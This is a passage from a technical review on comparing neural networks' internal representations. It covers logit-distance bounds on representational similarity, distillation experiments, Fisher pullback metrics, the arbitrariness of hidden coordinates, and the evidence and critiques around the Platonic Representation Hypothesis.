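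Fisher–Rao distance has the same weakness when it compares the two models' outputs for one input. With ρ at 12, this distance is only 0.06 out of a maximum of π. The result is very different if we measure the distances between inputs within each model and then compare the two sets of distances by rank, as Picozzi did for language models. With one input per class, neighbouring classes in the pentagon model are 3.08 apart and other pairs are 3.14 apart. The star model reverses this order, so the rank correlation is −1. The output distances contain the arrangement of the classes, but only in differences of about 2%.

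Nielsen and colleagues also looked for such permutations in practice. They trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer, so that they could plot the embeddings. The truck embeddings lay between those of cars and ships in one training run, and between those of cars and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

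This shows that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. It is not an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is far from small. The two-unit layer also makes permutations more likely, since ten classes on a plane cannot all be equally far apart. In nine or more dimensions they can be, and then a rotation or reflection can undo any permutation. The theorem still applies in higher dimensions, but it only establishes that dissimilar pairs exist, not that training often produces them.

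### A distance that does give a guarantee

To rule out the counterexample, a distance between outputs has to take unlikely labels into account. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, they divide the log-probabilities by a scale ψ, the standard deviation over inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). They then measure how much the difference between the two models varies from input to input:

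$$\max_y\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]}.$$

The full distance includes the same comparison for the reference label, another with inputs and labels swapped, and two terms with very small weights that make it a true distance. In a simulation of the counterexample, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ grew, while this distance stayed at 1.32.

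If the distance between two models' output distributions is ε and their embeddings have M units, a measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings, after a linear map based on the unembeddings, is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two units and about 0.0001 for 4,096 units. The two-unit CIFAR-10 models were 1.55 apart. The bound is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, although distance and dissimilarity also rose and fell together outside its range. In small classifiers of points on a plane, wider networks had both closer distributions and more similar embeddings.

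Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' logits, shifted so that they average to zero for each input, then

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

This is the last column of the pentagon and star table, where the distance grows as the KL divergence vanishes. They prove that

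$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\mu_M},$$

where μ<sub>M</sub> is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. The bound is weak if that model hardly uses one of its M dimensions. The embeddings and the unembeddings can each have perfect canonical correlations even when the outputs differ, so Nielsen and colleagues also define a dissimilarity that takes both into account. It is zero only when the logit distance is zero, and the logit distance bounds it too.

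The relation to Fisher information explains why KL divergence gives no such guarantee. For a small change u in the logits, the KL divergence is about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Fisher information matrix of the logits, whereas the squared logit distance is uᵀu. No eigenvalue of H exceeds 1, so the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence. When a model is confident, all the eigenvalues of H are close to zero, so a large change in the logits can have a tiny KL divergence. This weighting makes Fisher information a good measure of changes in behaviour, but it also removes much of the information about how the embeddings are arranged.

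A bound in the other direction requires every label's probability to be at least some τ:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00001, and the factor multiplying the KL divergence is then about 53 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of 53,000. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound even weaker. A better proof would not tighten the bound much, since Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable.

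### What students learn from a teacher's outputs

These results matter for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The usual training objective is KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with the squared logit distance on three tasks: points on spirals in seven classes, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and artificial images of 33 kinds of bird. The results on test data were:

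| Task | Training objective | Student's accuracy | KL divergence from teacher | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spirals | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| spirals | logit distance | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | logit distance | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| birds | KL | 92.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| birds | logit distance | 91.9% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

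CIFAR-100 provides the clearest comparison because the two kinds of student were almost equally far from the teacher in KL divergence, yet those trained on logits had much more similar embeddings. On the other two tasks, the students trained on KL divergence were also further from the teacher in KL divergence, so their dissimilar embeddings may partly reflect a poorer fit to the teacher's outputs.

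In the bird task, students can lose information that the teacher represents. The teacher had also learned to represent a feature of each bird, such as the colour of its breast, and a linear classifier could identify this feature from the teacher's embeddings with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 72% on the embeddings of students trained on logit distance, and 75% for a variant that uses absolute differences between logits. For students trained on KL divergence it was only 6%, when guessing would give 3%, even though these students were the best at identifying the kind of bird.

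If a teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained to match the teacher's logits will learn that noise too. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, which have many more unlikely labels than these classifiers.

### Why the output metric cannot describe a layer

So far the comparison has concerned the last hidden layer. For a given network, pulling the output's Fisher metric back to an earlier layer, and then to the inputs, gives the same metric on the inputs whichever layer is chosen. So although two networks' metrics share coordinates on the inputs, this method can't compare their earlier layers separately.

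The reason is the chain rule. Let $J_{x\to\ell}$ be the Jacobian of layer ℓ with respect to the input, and $J_{\ell\to z}$ the Jacobian of the logits with respect to layer ℓ. The Jacobian of the whole network is their product:

$$J_{x\to z}=J_{\ell\to z}\,J_{x\to\ell}.$$

The Fisher metric at layer ℓ is $G_\ell=J_{\ell\to z}^\top HJ_{\ell\to z}$. Pulling it back to the input gives

$$J_{x\to\ell}^\top G_\ell\,J_{x\to\ell}=(J_{\ell\to z}J_{x\to\ell})^\top H\,(J_{\ell\to z}J_{x\to\ell})=J_{x\to z}^\top HJ_{x\to z}.$$

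The right-hand side does not contain ℓ. For example, suppose that networks A and B both output the sum of the two input coordinates as a logit. At p = 0.5, the metrics at their hidden layers are

$$G_A=0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_B=0.25\begin{pmatrix}1/9&1/3\\1/3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

B's hidden layer triples the first coordinate, so pulling $G_B$ back to the input multiplies its first row and first column by 3, which gives $G_A$. A's hidden layer copies the input, so pulling $G_A$ back leaves it unchanged. The two results match because B's next layer undoes the stretch. Metric similarity analysis with this metric would give A and B a distance of zero.

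The derivation assumes that the input affects the output only through layer ℓ. If a connection skips the layer, the layer's representation must also include the activations that connection carries. In a Transformer, the layer must include the hidden states at every token position, since a later position can affect the prediction too.

The result also applies only to steps that a change of input can cause. A straight path between two hidden states, like the ones Yu and colleagues use, can pass through activations that no input produces. The later layers' response to these activations is not part of the network's input–output function, so lengths along such paths can differ between layers. These lengths describe how the later layers would respond to an intervention, not how the network encodes its inputs.

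To describe the encoding itself, a researcher must measure a step at layer ℓ, before later layers act on it. The metric is $J_{x\to\ell}^\top\Sigma^{-1}J_{x\to\ell}$, where Σ is an assumed noise covariance. Assuming equal noise on every unit treats the network's own units as the right scale, and it puts A and B 2/3 apart under metric similarity analysis. Setting Σ to the covariance matrix of the layer's activations instead assumes that the noise has the same shape as the signal. Stretching the layer then changes J and Σ in ways that cancel, so A and B have the same metric. But this choice greatly magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and it makes the result depend on the sample of inputs.

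The output metric therefore describes the network's behaviour but not any particular layer. Measuring a layer directly requires a metric that depends on an assumption about the layer's coordinates. How much this assumption matters depends on whether those coordinates are arbitrary.

### Are hidden coordinates arbitrary?

The case for calling them arbitrary is simplest in a network with two linear layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

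$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),$$

so one can transform the hidden layer by Q without changing any output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that minimises the squared error on a given training set. They found that the hidden layer can have almost any geometry. In one task, a network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The table of similarities between items then showed nothing of the hierarchy.

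The freedom to change a network's weights without changing its outputs can make comparisons of hidden layers meaningless. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the set of solutions, keeping the outputs on the training data fixed. RSA scores between unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. When they used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another, the accuracy depended mostly on the type of solution. Hidden layers that retained information irrelevant to the task predicted other layers well, even in networks that computed a different function.

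The opposing argument is that real networks do not wander freely among these solutions. Braun and colleagues themselves identify a pressure that removes most of the freedom. If small random errors affect the weights, the expected loss is, with suitably scaled noise,

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+c\Big),$$

where P is the number of training inputs, the columns of X are those inputs, and c is a constant. A robust network must therefore keep both its hidden activations and its next layer's weights small. All solutions that minimise this loss have the same Gram matrix, so their hidden geometry is fixed up to rotation and reflection.

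For example, suppose that the next layer in each of networks A and B reproduces the two input coordinates. For the four corners of the square, the two squared norms add up to 10 for A and 41.1 for B. Multiplying both of A's units by about 0.71 and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate brings the sum to its minimum of 8. The optimal representation is a square, and B's rectangle is much less robust.

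Robustness to noise in the inputs does not fix a network's hidden geometry, and neither does good performance on new data. Keeping the sum of squared weights small does, and weight decay, a common training method, encourages this. But the resulting Gram matrix usually differs from the one that noise in the weights favours. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a fixed hidden geometry, and still have an RSA score below 1.

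Nonlinear layers also limit which internal changes leave the output the same. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Reordering these units preserves the output, as does multiplying one by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Rotating the activations does not work in general, because the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after negative values are replaced with zero. The measures the two sides prefer, CKA and the Euclidean pullback, therefore don't suit ReLU networks very well. They ignore rotations, even though ReLUs do not allow them in general, and respond to the rescaling of single units, even though it can leave the output unchanged.

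Normalisation rules out some of that rescaling. Many language models divide each activation vector in a layer by its root mean square. If networks A and B both do this, A's vector (1, 1) stays the same, whereas B's vector (3, 1) becomes (1.34, 0.45). Dividing B's first entry by 3 then gives (0.45, 0.45), which is 0.45 times A's result. For the input (1, 0), the same steps give 0.33 times A's result. Since the factor depends on the input, no fixed linear map in the next layer can undo the stretch. A rotation can still be undone, because it does not change the root mean square. With this kind of normalisation, the network's own units set a meaningful scale, up to one overall factor.

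Even so, these restrictions leave considerable freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted it so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, but the predicted probabilities could change, so this was not an exact change of coordinates. In another test, they rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with no outgoing connections, which kept the outputs exactly the same. After these changes, the table of similarities no longer showed the structure of the task.

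The altered networks were as accurate as the originals without noise in the weights, but their accuracy fell faster when noise was added. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The original networks started from small weights, which encourage rich learning, and their hidden layers reflected the digit classes. Training thus produced a much more orderly geometry than the function required.

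A Euclidean metric on a hidden layer is easiest to defend when two networks share an architecture and a training method, because the same influences have shaped their coordinates. Otherwise, a difference in the metric may reflect the architecture or training method rather than a different way of solving the task. In ReLU networks, a researcher can rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, without changing the outputs. Recomputing the score then shows how much it depends on the scale of individual units.

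## Are different networks converging on the same internal model?

Two networks can do a task equally well with very different hidden layers. If separately trained networks still arrange their inputs alike, something about the data or the training must be responsible. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks generally become more alike as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

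The best-known evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision networks such as DINOv2 processed the pictures, language models processed the captions, and the paper measured their agreement by mutual nearest neighbours. For each captioned picture, this measure lists the k closest pictures in the vision network and the k closest captions in the language model, then reports the share of items on both lists. With k = 10, language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision networks. This trend was weak when agreement was measured with CKA.

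The agreement was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2 and a language model of 3 billion parameters. The two models shared 13.5% of their neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. The case for convergence therefore rests on the upward trend with model size, which is easy to misread if size itself affects the score.

### How width and depth inflate scores

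Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width, through the bias in the usual CKA formula. Suppose that two layers of d units respond to n inputs with independent noise of variance 1. The true covariance between any unit in one layer and any unit in the other is zero, but the covariance in a sample has a mean square of 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the numerator of CKA is about d²/n. Each layer's covariance with itself has a squared norm of about d + d²/n, which gives

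$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

When d is much smaller than n, this baseline is close to d/n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive. With n = 1,024 inputs and d = 4,096 units, the width of Llama-3-8B, the baseline is 4096/(1024 + 4096), or 0.8. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their effective number of dimensions should replace d. With 100 effective dimensions, the baseline is 0.09.

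The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the networks' width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected overlap is 10/1023, or about 0.0098.

Depth inflates similarity scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with two layers each give four scores, while two with 32 layers each give 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 would average more than three. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. This inflation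 affects both neighbour overlap and CKA.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by measuring what the whole procedure produces when the inputs no longer correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same order for all its layers. Recompute every score and keep the highest again.
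3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times. Pool these results with $s$ and find the value τ that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$, so that chance gives 0 and perfect similarity still gives 1.

For example, a single pair of layers might have a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,024 units each, all with equal variance and each correlated with one unit of the other layer. With 1,024 inputs, the usual formula gives about 0.625. Shuffled inputs give about 0.5, with little variation, so the calibrated score is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which recovers the true value of 0.25.

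They then repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's ability to predict text:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the diagonal left out | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
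| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only pairs with DINOv2. The second row suggests that width is not the whole explanation, because leaving out the diagonal already removes most of width's effect. The remaining correlation of 0.65 may come largely from the search over layers.

Calibration removes much of the trend in the global measures, but not all of the similarity. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, though better language models no longer had clearly higher CKA scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. Video and language models gave a similar result, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the larger video networks.

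### Do neighbours also lie at the same distances?

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They used CKA with an RBF kernel, which depends only on the closest inputs when its bandwidth is small. With a bandwidth of 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 but calibrated scores were close to 0.

This test may be unable to detect real agreement. Koepke and colleagues report that a picture and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in DINOv2. If the activation vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two such pictures is 0.4, and the kernel gives them a similarity of exp(−20), about 0.000000002. Both Gram matrices are then almost identity matrices, whatever the distances are. Shuffling the inputs barely changes an identity matrix, so the calibrated score can measure almost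 nothing.

A more direct test comes from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, who keep the neighbours that two networks share and weight each by how well its distances match. If the distance between two inputs is $D_X$ in one network and $D_Y$ in the other, after each network's distances have been rescaled to a common range, the weight is

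$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here τ sets the tolerance. Lowering it reduced the agreement and flattened the trend with model capability. But the stricter settings require nearly identical distances. A 10% difference gives a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01, and the strictest setting tested was 0.0001. The results show that separately trained networks do not share exact distances, but few people would expect them to. The results do not show whether better models agree more closely at a tolerance of, say, 20%.

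You and colleagues also dispute that the convergence is only local. They compared the networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all the inputs using links with the shortest possible total length. The overlap between the trees also rose with capability after calibration. However, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of it. The tree therefore contains much of the same information as the local measure, along with links between distant groups.

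Finally, they replaced straight-line distances with distances from a Riemannian metric, which they estimated from how nearby activations vary. The networks' relations again matched much more closely than their distances. The mismatch is therefore less likely to arise only because straight lines leave a curved surface, although this result depends on the metric they chose. That metric is not a pullback metric, so it doesn't measure how the networks respond to small changes in their inputs.

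### How fine is the agreement?

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the surviving agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and they may share little more than a broad category with the input they are compared with. A picture of a car might have other cars as neighbours in both networks because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose for the vision network and a caption about the same make for the language model.

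When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Both final values are very low, though still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. The overlap stayed about the same when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to always cover the closest 1%. Two language models given the same captions still agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time in a collection of a million, so large collections do not make agreement impossible.

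The trend with capability also depended on what fraction of the inputs counted as neighbours. In a collection of a million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when only the closest ten inputs counted, but they did when the closest 1% counted. Gröger and colleagues had found that the trend was clearest with ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, and flatter with 100. Any convergence these tests detect therefore concerns groups of roughly 1% of the inputs. Koepke and colleagues go further and interpret the global and local results as reflecting the same coarse overlap, but that doesn't explain why only neighbour overlap kept its trend. One possible reason is that CKA depends mainly on a few dominant directions that even weaker models already share.

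Their tests on ImageNet photographs give some support for this. With detailed 500-word captions, the agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision networks by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA with Spearman's correlation. Keeping only the three largest directions of variation raised the RSA score between vision and language from 0.55 to 0.75. Networks of the same kind agreed on the smaller directions, so those directions were not just noise.

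Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continues in newer language models. The trend partly held when they measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text, but not when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. They used the same vision networks throughout, so better ones might have allowed further convergence.

### When a caption leaves things out

Low agreement between images and text can also come from the captions. Two people describing the same photograph mention different things, and a language model represents their captions differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this effect from a real difference between models by using several captions of each scene. If the variation between captions is unrelated to any variation on the image side, linear CKA is a product:

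$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^*\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}.$$

CKA* compares the average representations of each scene. The factors A range from 0 to 1 and measure how reliably one image or caption represents that average. If B is the covariance of a model's average representations and W is the covariance of the variation around them, then $A=\|B\|_F/\|B+W\|_F$. For photographs, each scene has only one image, so $A_{\text{image}}$ is 1 and the corrected score is the observed score divided by $A_{\text{text}}$.

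Kutlu compared a large version of DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. Four of them show how the correction works:

| Language model | Photographs: observed CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA | Video: observed CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.548 |
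| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.546 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6, which was trained to give similar sentences similar representations, has the highest observed scores because it is less sensitive to wording. The correction removes its lead over the Pythia models. In the Pythia family, the observed score falls as the models grow, mostly because text reliability falls, and the corrected score hardly changes. For the BLOOM family on photographs, reliability also accounts for about two thirds of the proportional rise in observed score with model size. A trend in raw scores can therefore overstate either convergence or divergence.

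The correction relies on estimates from only a few captions, so Kutlu tested whether two captions could predict the score obtained by averaging more. For videos, the predictions for 6, 12 and 18 captions had an average error of at most 0.004. For photographs, the errors were larger, and the method missed the accuracy target Kutlu had set in advance. The correction is also unsafe when reliability is close to zero. In one early layer of Pythia-160M, it raised the CKA from 0.004 to 0.919, a value Kutlu advises against interpreting.

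On photographs, Pythia-6.9B's corrected score is almost equal to the 0.679 between DINOv2 and the most similar vision network from another family. On video, the text score is clearly lower, at 0.546 compared with 0.684. These scores are compatible with the finer differences that Koepke and colleagues found, because CKA gives most weight to the broad distinctions on which vision and language agree best.

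### What makes separately trained networks agree?

If networks converge because they learn the same structure, noisy or scarce data should make them less alike. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, tested this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A fixed linear rule generates the correct outputs, and noise is added to them. Two linear networks with one hidden layer each learn the rule from separate samples of n examples with d input coordinates. Write α for n/d, and S for the signal-to-noise ratio. Under some assumptions about the networks' weights and inputs, the correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers learn is

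$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\quad(\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\quad(\alpha<1).$$

More data does not always make networks more alike. With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 when there are half as many training examples as coordinates, since many solutions fit the data and small starting weights lead training to a simple one. The correlation falls to 0 when the two numbers are equal, because the network can only just fit every example and has to fit the noise exactly. It rises to 0.83 with twice as many examples as coordinates, and to 0.98 with ten times as many. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in networks with ReLUs and in image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, though in the ReLU networks the agreement did not fall to zero.

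They also conclude that agreement is separate from performance. In the linear case with more examples than coordinates, a stronger signal raises the agreement and leaves the prediction error unchanged. This partly depends on how one measures error. With the noise held fixed, the same absolute error is a smaller fraction of a stronger signal, so the networks have in that sense learned the rule better. Still, their results are a reason not to treat high agreement as proof that two networks have learned the truth, or low agreement as proof that one performs badly.

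*Contravariance Theory* explains convergence differently, arguing that hard tasks have few solutions. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which an affine map turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which the units match one to one apart from their scale. Its first main theorem states that weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. A ReLU unit switches on abruptly at zero, which causes a change of slope in the next layer. An affine map can move or stretch this change of slope but cannot remove it, so both networks' units must switch on at the same inputs. If solving the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d, the share of matched units is at least m/d.

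A second group of theorems, which the paper calls zippering, shows that if two minimal solutions to a hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer. For networks that meet the conditions, this would extend to earlier layers the linear equivalence that Roeder and colleagues proved for the last hidden layer. But the conditions exclude networks with many redundant units. If a task requires only 50 units and the layer has 1,000, the first theorem guarantees a match for just 5% of them. The theory is consistent with the altered networks of Braun and colleagues, which solved their tasks with arbitrary hidden geometries, because duplicating units makes a network far from minimal and rescaling them leaves them matched apart from scale.

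Strong alignment ignores differences in scale between matching units, so strongly aligned networks can still have a low linear CKA. The two networks that map the corners of the square to (±1, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±1) match unit for unit up to scale, yet their CKA is only 0.02. A low CKA therefore does not rule out strong alignment unless the researcher first removes differences in unit scale.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a stronger result, under stronger assumptions, for networks that learn from different kinds of data. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns by predicting the representation of one view from another view of the same thing. If images and texts describe the same world, and paired views always show the same state of it, both networks are solving the same learning problem in different coordinates. Their representations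 then agree up to a rotation, which would give a CKA of 1. In practice, a JEPA with 33 million parameters, trained on the texts of 50 million web images, scored 0.125 on the original benchmark, about as high as language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. This supports the idea that the training pairs matter more than size, although a score of 0.125 is still far from showing a shared representation.

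### What combinations of scores suggest

Each kind of measure covers a different part of what people mean by an internal model. CKA mainly shows whether two networks share their largest distinctions between inputs, and neighbour overlap whether they form the same groups. MSA and principal distortions show which small changes each network registers strongly. Output geometry shows which inputs lead to similar predictions. The most informative cases are those in which two measures disagree:

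| Result | What it suggests | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| High CKA, low MSA similarity | The networks share a broad layout but encode changes within it differently, as if they had learned different features for the same task | Tiny ripples or errors in the derivatives; one network has collapsed a direction; later layers undo the difference |
| High output agreement, low activation agreement | The networks make similar predictions from differently arranged hidden states | A few dominant directions or an arbitrary choice of coordinates lower the activation score; the output measure misses real disagreements |
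| Shared neighbours, different distances | The networks form similar groups but give different weight to the differences between and within them | Too few inputs to reveal finer disagreement; noisy captions; a tolerance so strict that no two networks would pass |
| Similar layout, different sensitivity to small changes | The networks draw the same broad distinctions but rely on different details of the input | The changes never occur in natural inputs; one network ignores a direction entirely, so the ratio has no upper limit; the effect disappears for larger changes |

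Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's rich and lazy networks show the first result. The divergent reading is well supported for these networks because the researchers controlled how each one learned. Picozzi's language models, whose outputs agreed at 0.88, show the second result, and the rival explanations for it remain open.

A useful check on the third result is to enlarge the set of inputs until the neighbours are close in meaning as well as in rank, and to average several captions of each scene. The fourth needs to be tested with distortions limited to the ways natural inputs vary. The distortions used on AlexNet and ResNet50 also affected the two networks' answers differently, so the networks differed in more than their derivatives.

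All four comparisons need a baseline for how much two networks differ when nobody would say their internal models differ. Researchers can measure it by training copies of one network from different random starting weights. If the copies show the same pattern as the two networks under study, the pattern reflects ordinary variation between training runs. If they don't, researchers can test whether the difference matters by changing the activations along it and measuring the effect on each network's output.
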